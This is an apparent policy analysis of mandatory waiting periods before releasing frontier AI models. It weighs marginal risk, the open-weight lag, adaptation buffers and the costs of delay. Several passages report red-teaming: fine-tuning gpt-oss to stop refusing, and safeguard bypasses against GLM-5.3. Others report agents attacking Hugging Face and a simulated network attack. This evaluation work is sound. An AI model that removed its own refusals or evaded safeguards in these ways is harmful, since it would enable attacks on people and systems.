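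Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering it from the training data. Some researchers have greatly reduced what models know about biological threats this way. But when OpenAI roughly halved the biology data for gpt-oss, the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model trained on the full amount. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better for removing knowledge of a whole field of science than for shaping a habit such as refusing harmful requests. It may not work for hacking at all, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

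Data filtering has to happen before training, so a developer can't use it during a 30-day wait. If reviewers find on day 20 that the finished model contains knowledge that should have been filtered out, the developer can retrain it, withhold it or publish it anyway. Anthropic got Fable 5 back online in under three weeks by adding a classifier, but users of published weights could run the model without one. The chance of an adequate voluntary response (a) is therefore probably lower for open-weight releases than for hosted ones, which makes a power to block release more valuable.

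### OpenAI's postponed model

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice. In June 2025, Sam Altman attributed the first delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025). In July, a week before the planned launch, he announced a second delay without a new date, saying the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, who led research at OpenAI, explained the caution by saying "This one can't be deprecated", as The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported. OpenAI published the model in two sizes on August 5, about three weeks late. It was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, according to Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025).

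Before the release, OpenAI staff tried to do what a well-funded attacker would do with the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed this attacker could spend at least $1 million on computing and knew how to train a model further, but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch. They first trained the larger model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

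OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions that the company wanted to answer:

- Could an attacker raise the model to OpenAI's "High" level of danger, at which it could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat?
- Would publishing it significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology?

OpenAI answered no to both questions. The altered model was generally no better than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

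A notice rule for open weights should require this kind of test, because attackers would not use the version that the developer trained. It is less clear what the three extra weeks accomplished, since OpenAI hasn't described any resulting change to the model. Meanwhile, Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking on July 25, too late for SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped OpenAI with the biology tests, to include it. The research group Epoch AI rates Qwen3 Thinking above gpt-oss-120b for general ability.

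### The case for counting only marginal risk

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already obtain. Wallace and colleagues gave this more weight than OpenAI had for earlier models, because the company could do so little after publishing the weights. Other open-weight developers can make the same argument. If three equally capable models are already online, stopping a fourth prevents almost no harm, but it deprives people of a model they could run privately, study closely and keep using for as long as they liked.

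Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

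In the test for whether a wait is worthwhile, L already measures marginal risk, because it counts only the harm that acting now would prevent. That harm is small if attackers have an equally good alternative. The marginal-risk argument is therefore sound, but its conclusion depends on which alternatives count. An open-weight model is a much better alternative for an attacker than a hosted model whose provider can spot the misuse and close the account. OpenAI was fairly strict with itself, since it compared a maliciously trained gpt-oss with open-weight rivals that it hadn't trained in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

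A series of small advances is harder to deal with. If each developer compares its model only with the latest open-weight release, ten releases might each add little risk and together add a great deal. A regulator could instead compare every model with what was available on a fixed date, such as the last time defenders had a chance to prepare. This rule would sometimes delay a model that added almost nothing by itself, and would achieve little unless it covered most developers.

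### How far open-weight models lag

The marginal risk of publishing a frontier model's weights depends on how soon someone else could publish an equally capable model. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, then finds the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than today's best open-weight model. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) ran their own tests on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026. In October, Barry measured the hacking ability of its successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

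| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by a stricter comparison |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
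| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

Six months is a reasonable round estimate of the lag between closed and open-weight models. The true lag may be longer, because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks and closed developers don't release everything they have. UK AISI thought the gap in hacking was closing, since it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's later, larger figure casts some doubt on that, though the two used different methods.

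Publishing a model's weights doesn't immediately let everyone run it. GLM-5.3 needs hardware that can hold at least 217 gigabytes (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2025) reported that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier within a year. A dangerous ability might therefore reach well-equipped groups after about six months and hobbyists some months later.

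### Thirty days or 180

Suppose a developer has finished a dangerous model and wants to publish its weights. Its rivals will have an equally capable model in 180 days. The table shows the first day on which anyone could download such a model.

| Length of wait | The developer publishes afterwards | It withholds the model, and rivals needn't wait | It withholds the model, and rivals must wait too |
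|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Day 30 | Day 180 | Day 210 |
| 180 days | Day 180 | Day 180 | Day 360 |

If rivals don't have to wait, the six-month delay gives defenders time to prepare, but the reviewers' conclusion no longer matters by the end because a rival publishes an equal model that day. A 30-day review that leads the developer to withhold the model gives defenders the same six months, and it delays the release by only a month if the model turns out to be safe. The longer delay is better only if reviewers would have missed the danger in the first month.

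Applying the delay to rivals too adds another 30 or 180 days. More importantly, it gives reviewers a chance to find the same danger in the rivals' models, and those developers might then withhold their weights as well.

The effect on L is large. Suppose the model would do $1 billion of harm, spread evenly over the two years that defenders need to catch up. Withholding it prevents all of that harm if nobody else publishes an equally capable model, but only $250 million if a rival does so after six months. With the other figures from the starting case unchanged, the rival's release would reduce the value of a review from $15 million to $3.75 million.

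Even a six-month lead is a generous assumption for a company that competes mainly with other open-weight developers. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3, which was better at hacking, by July 27. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was better still, on August 28. With a lead of about six weeks, the review in the example would be worth less than $1 million. A U.S. rule that covered only American developers wouldn't have delayed any of these three models.

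Outside testers used the short gap before Kimi K3's planned open-weight release to assess the model. Moonshot offered it through a hosted service on July 16, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later, four days before the deadline for publishing the weights. The testers found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Still, their assessment was much more timely than CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which CAISI finished 22 days after that model's weights were public. Nothing in the Kimi K3 assessment suggests that the testers could have stopped Moonshot from releasing the weights if the results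 had been worse.

### What distillation changes

Followers may catch up faster by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that one American official considered distillation the main reason for the shrinking gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

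The effect of a delay depends on whether followers need the new model's outputs to catch up. Suppose followers are 180 days behind, and the government reviews a new closed model for 30 days before anyone else can use it. If the followers need the model's outputs, they can't start until day 30 and catch up on about day 210, so defenders who get access on day 30 still have 180 days to prepare. But if the followers rely on their own research, they catch up on day 180, and the defenders have only 150 days. A review that excludes defenders can therefore shorten their head start, so at least some of them should have access during the review.

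Mythos Preview offers a little evidence of how long a delay stays useful. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, so rivals had few of its outputs to copy. Less than five months later, Z.ai published a model that could also build complete cyberattacks without human help. Z.ai apparently didn't need to distill Mythos Preview, although it might have learned from other American models that were available to the public.

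### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer". She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that using this time well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had earlier argued, along related lines, that preparing society complements limits on what models can do.

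The buffer for Mythos Preview lasted 143 days, if it began with Anthropic's announcement on April 7 and ended when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai added the last two weeks by delaying the weights to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation.

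The safeguards were still weak afterwards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers had found similar weaknesses in other open-weight models.

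The buffer may or may not have completely run out. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the level closed models had reached by early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own figures, which Cornelißen reports, show GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Fable 5 at finding software flaws but behind at exploiting them. Attackers had probably caught up at finding flaws before they caught up at exploiting them.

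Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched by then. Software makers also have to get patches to users sooner after publishing the corrected code, because that code shows attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

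Six months is enough for much of that work, but it is much too short to prepare for a new biological threat if this means developing a vaccine, testing it and producing enough for everyone. For such dangers, the buffer would have to last years, and one developer can't achieve that by waiting if others are six months behind.

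## What delay costs

Waiting years for a vaccine would do far more harm than waiting 30 days for a test result. The harm done by waiting is c in the test for whether a wait is worthwhile. Nobody has measured it for long or short delays in AI, because no government has made every developer wait a fixed time before releasing a model. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Europe, where new models have sometimes arrived later than in the United States. Most other figures come from theoretical models or are simply assertions.

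### When models reached Europe late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. These percentages equal about 41 and 26 releases, so the study's total of 68 cases apparently counts a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both markets.

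GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seemed to have more trouble than text-only models. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that companies also commonly blame the AI Act and the EU's competition rules for large online platforms. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study and nobody could yet enforce them.

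The most serious delay kept Europeans from using the Claude 3 Opus web app for 71 days while it was the highest-ranked model in the world, though European software developers could build the model into their products as soon as Americans could. UK users never had to wait for the top-ranked model. Delays have become rarer, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026.

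The study has not gone through formal peer review, and it describes its explanations as tentative. A company may prefer to blame a regulator for a product that wasn't ready. More importantly, the study counts releases without estimating the losses from each delay, so a minor model that Europe never received counts as much as a flagship. Fortune (2025) published a commentary that treated the late arrival of Sora, OpenAI's video tool, as part of a troubling trend for European innovation, but a list of late products doesn't show how much Europeans lost by waiting.

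These delays also affected only one market, so European businesses without a new model had to compete with American businesses that had it. That wouldn't happen if everyone waited the same 30 days. But European regulators could watch what happened in the United States while they waited, and no one would have that evidence under a common waiting period.

### A later release or a slower pace

A 30-day wait can delay every model by 30 days if reviews can overlap, but it can slow the whole industry if reviews must happen one at a time.

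Google's recent releases are a good test because they came quickly. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Suppose a developer finishes four models at even intervals over seven weeks. The table shows the day it could release each one.

| Model | Finished | 30-day reviews that overlap | 30-day reviews, one at a time | 90-day reviews that overlap | 90-day reviews, one at a time |
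|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Second | Day 16 | Day 46 | Day 60 | Day 106 | Day 180 |
| Third | Day 33 | Day 63 | Day 90 | Day 123 | Day 270 |
| Fourth | Day 49 | Day 79 | Day 120 | Day 139 | Day 360 |

Suppose a developer finishes four models in seven weeks and each needs a 30-day review. If the reviews overlap, every model is 30 days late, and the developer still releases all four within a seven-week span. If reviewers can handle only one model at a time, the fourth is 71 days late and the queue keeps growing. A regulator therefore needs enough staff to run several reviews at once, or a rule that covers fewer models.

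Even if a 30-day delay never grows, users keep losing value because they are always 30 days behind. If the value of AI to its users doubled every year, they would be missing about 5.5% of it at any moment with a 30-day delay and about 16% with a 90-day delay. The faster AI improves, the more value users lose for each day of delay.

A delay also slows progress if a developer can't start building one model until it has released the previous one, perhaps because it needs the revenue or evidence from real users. If each model takes 60 days to build, adding a 30-day wait to every cycle would cut the developer's output from about six models a year to four. This is a good reason to let staff use a model internally, under close monitoring, while outsiders review it.

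The 90 days in the May draft of Executive Order 14409 can be longer than an entire product cycle, which is a common objection to the draft. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, and Neon replaced it in the Gemini app seven weeks later, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*. But if both models had waited 90 days, Argon would have come out on December 29 and Neon on February 16, still seven weeks apart. Argon would have been out of date when it came out only if competitors hadn't had to wait too.

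The objection is stronger from the developer's side. By day 49 of Argon's review, Google would have had a better model ready. It could have abandoned Argon, wasting the reviewers' work, or spent money launching a model it already planned to replace.

The length of a product cycle also depends on which products count. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes a rapid series of smaller models. Meanwhile, the flagship that Google's chief executive had promised for June had still not come out in September. When Argon eventually came out, it was Google's first closed model above the Flash class in more than seven months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A 90-day delay is longer than the gap between routine updates but much shorter than the gap before Argon.

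A rule that covered only large advances would avoid most of this problem. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' combined index of ability, one point above Carbon, the model Google had announced three weeks earlier. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster and cheaper model for everyday work, scored 54, according to launch notes by the programmer Simon Willison. If reviewers had already examined Carbon, there would be little reason to hold Hydrogen for another 30 days unless it had a dangerous ability that Carbon lacked.

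Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) notes that Google also chose to give Argon and then Carbon to selected users before the public. Only the days that a rule adds belong in c. If a developer would have spent 20 days on a limited release anyway, and the rule allows limited releases during the wait, a 30-day period delays the public release by only 10 days.

### What users and developers lose

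While people wait for a new model, they can keep using the old one, so they lose only the difference between the two. Artificial Analysis measured part of that difference for Neon and the older model, Carbon. In its tests, Neon cost $6.44 and took about 21 minutes per task, while Carbon cost $7.76 and took 36 minutes. A business that ran 1,000 such tasks on Carbon during a 30-day wait would spend about $1,320 more than it would have on Neon. But Carbon launched at half price, and a business that still had that discount would have paid less by staying with Carbon.

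Delaying a model with many users can be expensive even if each user would gain only a little from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model is worth $10 a month more than the old one to each of 20 million people. A 30-day wait then costs them $200 million. With the other figures from the starting case (a 5% chance of danger, 60% detection, and half of discoveries changing the outcome), the wait is worthwhile only if a dangerous release would do more than about $13 billion of harm that withdrawal couldn't prevent. The risk of fraud or bad advice is therefore unlikely to justify delaying a popular hosted model, and the case for waiting has to rest on the risk of catastrophe.

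Developers usually describe the cost of delay as lost revenue, which can be a misleading measure of the cost to society. If customers buy a competitor's model instead, the developer loses money but society may lose very little. If no competitor has anything as good, lost revenue underestimates the cost, because it leaves out the value users would have gained beyond the price they paid. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, points out that competition may leave most of the economic value with users, and uses this to explain why frontier regulation could matter for growth even in a country with few frontier developers.

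Preparing for a review also takes work before the waiting period begins. In *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021), a self-driving start-up describes applying to operate in a European city in late 2018. It spent three months on technical requirements and four more on over 40 scenarios, including a backup plan for rainy days in a dry city. It then received a permit that lasted one month. This is one company's account of an approval rule, so it is poor evidence about a 30-day notice period. But it suggests that a regulator could make a short wait burdensome by asking for too much before the wait begins.

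Some losses are harder to express in money. Starting Project Glasswing a month later would have given attackers more time to find the same software flaws first, although the backlog of unpatched flaws would have limited defenders' losses. Giving defenders access during the review would avoid most of this loss.

Delaying a model can also delay its medical benefits. Suppose a new model leads scientists to a drug that will save 100 lives a day. If a 30-day wait makes the drug 30 days late, 3,000 people die who would have lived. This is true even if clinical trials take years, because starting a month later can still mean finishing a month later. But scientists would keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the drug would probably be late by much less than 30 days.

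### Rivals that don't have to wait

A country can apply its rule to every model sold there, wherever the developer is based. If the United States did this, American and Chinese companies would face the same wait there. But if the rule also covered American companies' releases abroad, a Chinese company could sell its model in Brazil a month before its American competitor.

Smaller countries have less influence over developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that developers might leave the British market rather than meet requirements they don't already follow elsewhere. British users would then lose the model while the danger remained in the rest of the world. This threat is credible because GovAI's data show that companies sometimes withheld models from the UK, although less often than from the EU.

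The more common worry for the United States is losing its lead to China. If that lead is only about six months, it matters a great deal whether a rule delays development by a fixed amount of time or slows its pace.

Suppose an American developer and a Chinese rival each need 60 days to produce a better model, and the American company is 180 days ahead. If a 30-day wait delays only public release, the American company keeps building at the same speed. Its products reach customers 150 days before its rival's instead of 180, and the lead stays at 150 days. If the American company can't begin its next model until each wait ends, it needs 90 days per model, and the rival catches up in about 18 months.

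A longer or stricter pause could also push AI development to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative countries, or underground, as Nick Bostrom (2026) suggests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. An exemption for national security might push it into the military, where the public would see less of it. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. Few developers seem likely to move abroad to avoid a 30-day wait, since moving would take far longer. Secret internal use is a more realistic worry because it doesn't require moving.

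### Rushing to start the clock

A waiting period can also change what developers do before it begins. If two companies are racing to release a model, the first to give notice can release first, so both have a reason to give notice early.

Suppose a developer normally spends 21 days on final tests. If the rule lets it give notice before those tests, it can run them during the 30-day wait, and the rule adds only nine days. That lowers c, but it also lowers the chance that reviewers find a danger, because they may be testing a version that the developer is about to change. If the wait starts only when the final version is ready, reviewers get the full 30 days with that version, and the public waits 30 days longer. A reasonable compromise would let reviewers begin on early versions but guarantee them a minimum period with the final one, perhaps ten days.

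Developers might also rush out a weak release before a new law takes effect, or describe a new model as an update to an old one. Nobody has measured how common this would be. The rise in unreported mergers after Congress changed the size threshold suggests that companies respond strongly to such boundaries when a lot of money is at stake.

### Two models that disagree about waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports delays of decades, while Bostrom's usually supports a few years at most, and often no delay. The models address different questions, and both concern much larger decisions than when to release one product.

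| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| What people are waiting for | A technology whose output grows 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points a year faster than the old one's | Superintelligence that raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400 |
| What could go wrong | Damage worth one to five times what an industry produces with the technology | Everyone dies |
| Whether people can reverse it | In half of industries | No |
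| How waiting helps | Years without a disaster are evidence that the technology is safe | Safety research reduces the risk |
| Best delay | 40 to 60 years until every industry uses it | Often none; otherwise usually months or a few years |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. They chose this by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, since they also wanted to include lesser harms. If there is a disaster, it takes 20 years on average to appear. An industry should switch to the new technology when

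**extra output this year > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck.**

μ is the current chance that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would appear, and η is the chance that the industry couldn't switch back. The product μ × λ × η starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year. That is small, but the loss would be enormous because the damage to the industry would be permanent.

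The estimate of 40 to 60 years depends heavily on the example's assumption that the new technology is initially no better than the old one. Adopting it early therefore brings no gain to offset the risk. On the paper's figures, even the safest industry should wait about 18 years if the technology improves slowly and nine if it improves quickly. A technology that was already much better would justify switching sooner. If every industry could switch back (η = 0), each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

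In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth lengthens the time until full adoption from about 40 years to almost 60. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth increases the possible damage. When the possible damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption. They stress that all these values are hugely uncertain, and add that adopting faster might be best if rules could prevent misuse.

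The paper's model gives weak support for a 30-day wait. People in the model learn only by watching whether a disaster happens, and 30 days without one would lower the chance of a disaster from 20% to about 19.93%. A short wait is justified only if testers learn much faster than that. The paper better supports a rule that targets particular uses. It shows that society can do better than an unregulated market by barring the technology from the most dangerous industries until a set date and letting other industries use it freely.

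Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and assumes that superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. On that assumption, if x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching therefore gives people more years on average whenever x is below about 97%.

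That startling figure comes from comparing "now" with "never". When Bostrom allows for waiting, the answer is much more cautious. Safety research reduces the risk over time, while people go on dying of other causes. If the initial risk is p<sub>0</sub> and research reduces it at a continuous rate r, the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)],

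where m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m<sub>1</sub> is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

With an initial risk of 20%, the best wait is about two and a half years if research halves the risk every year, and eight months if research cuts it by a tenth a year. If research cuts it by only a hundredth a year, waiting isn't worthwhile, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the reduction in risk.

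By the same reasoning, a 30-day review is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.2 percentage points, because a person in this model has about a 0.2% chance of dying in any 30 days. In the starting case, the review catches and changes the outcome of 1.5 releases in 100. If those releases would otherwise have killed everyone, the review would save about seven times as many lives, on average, as the delay would lose. The true threshold is probably lower, since the model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year and the actual figure is less than 1%.

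Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. His paper recommends moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. "Accelerating" fairly describes Bostrom's advice about reaching the capability, but it is a less accurate description of his advice to be ready to pause afterward.

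The two models reach different conclusions mainly because Bostrom's assumes a much larger gain relative to the possible loss. In his model, success gives people 1,360 extra years of life and failure takes away 40, a ratio of 34 to 1. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main case, the possible damage is at least as large as the technology's output. Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. Someone who cares equally about future generations would accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay of a few years would do them very little harm. Bostrom acknowledges that earlier work from that perspective could justify very long delays.

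When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best plan no longer sets a fixed launch date. Developers instead launch soon after the system passes and keep working on it if it fails. But the simulated tests are better at exposing terrible systems than at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one, so a system that passes may still be very dangerous.
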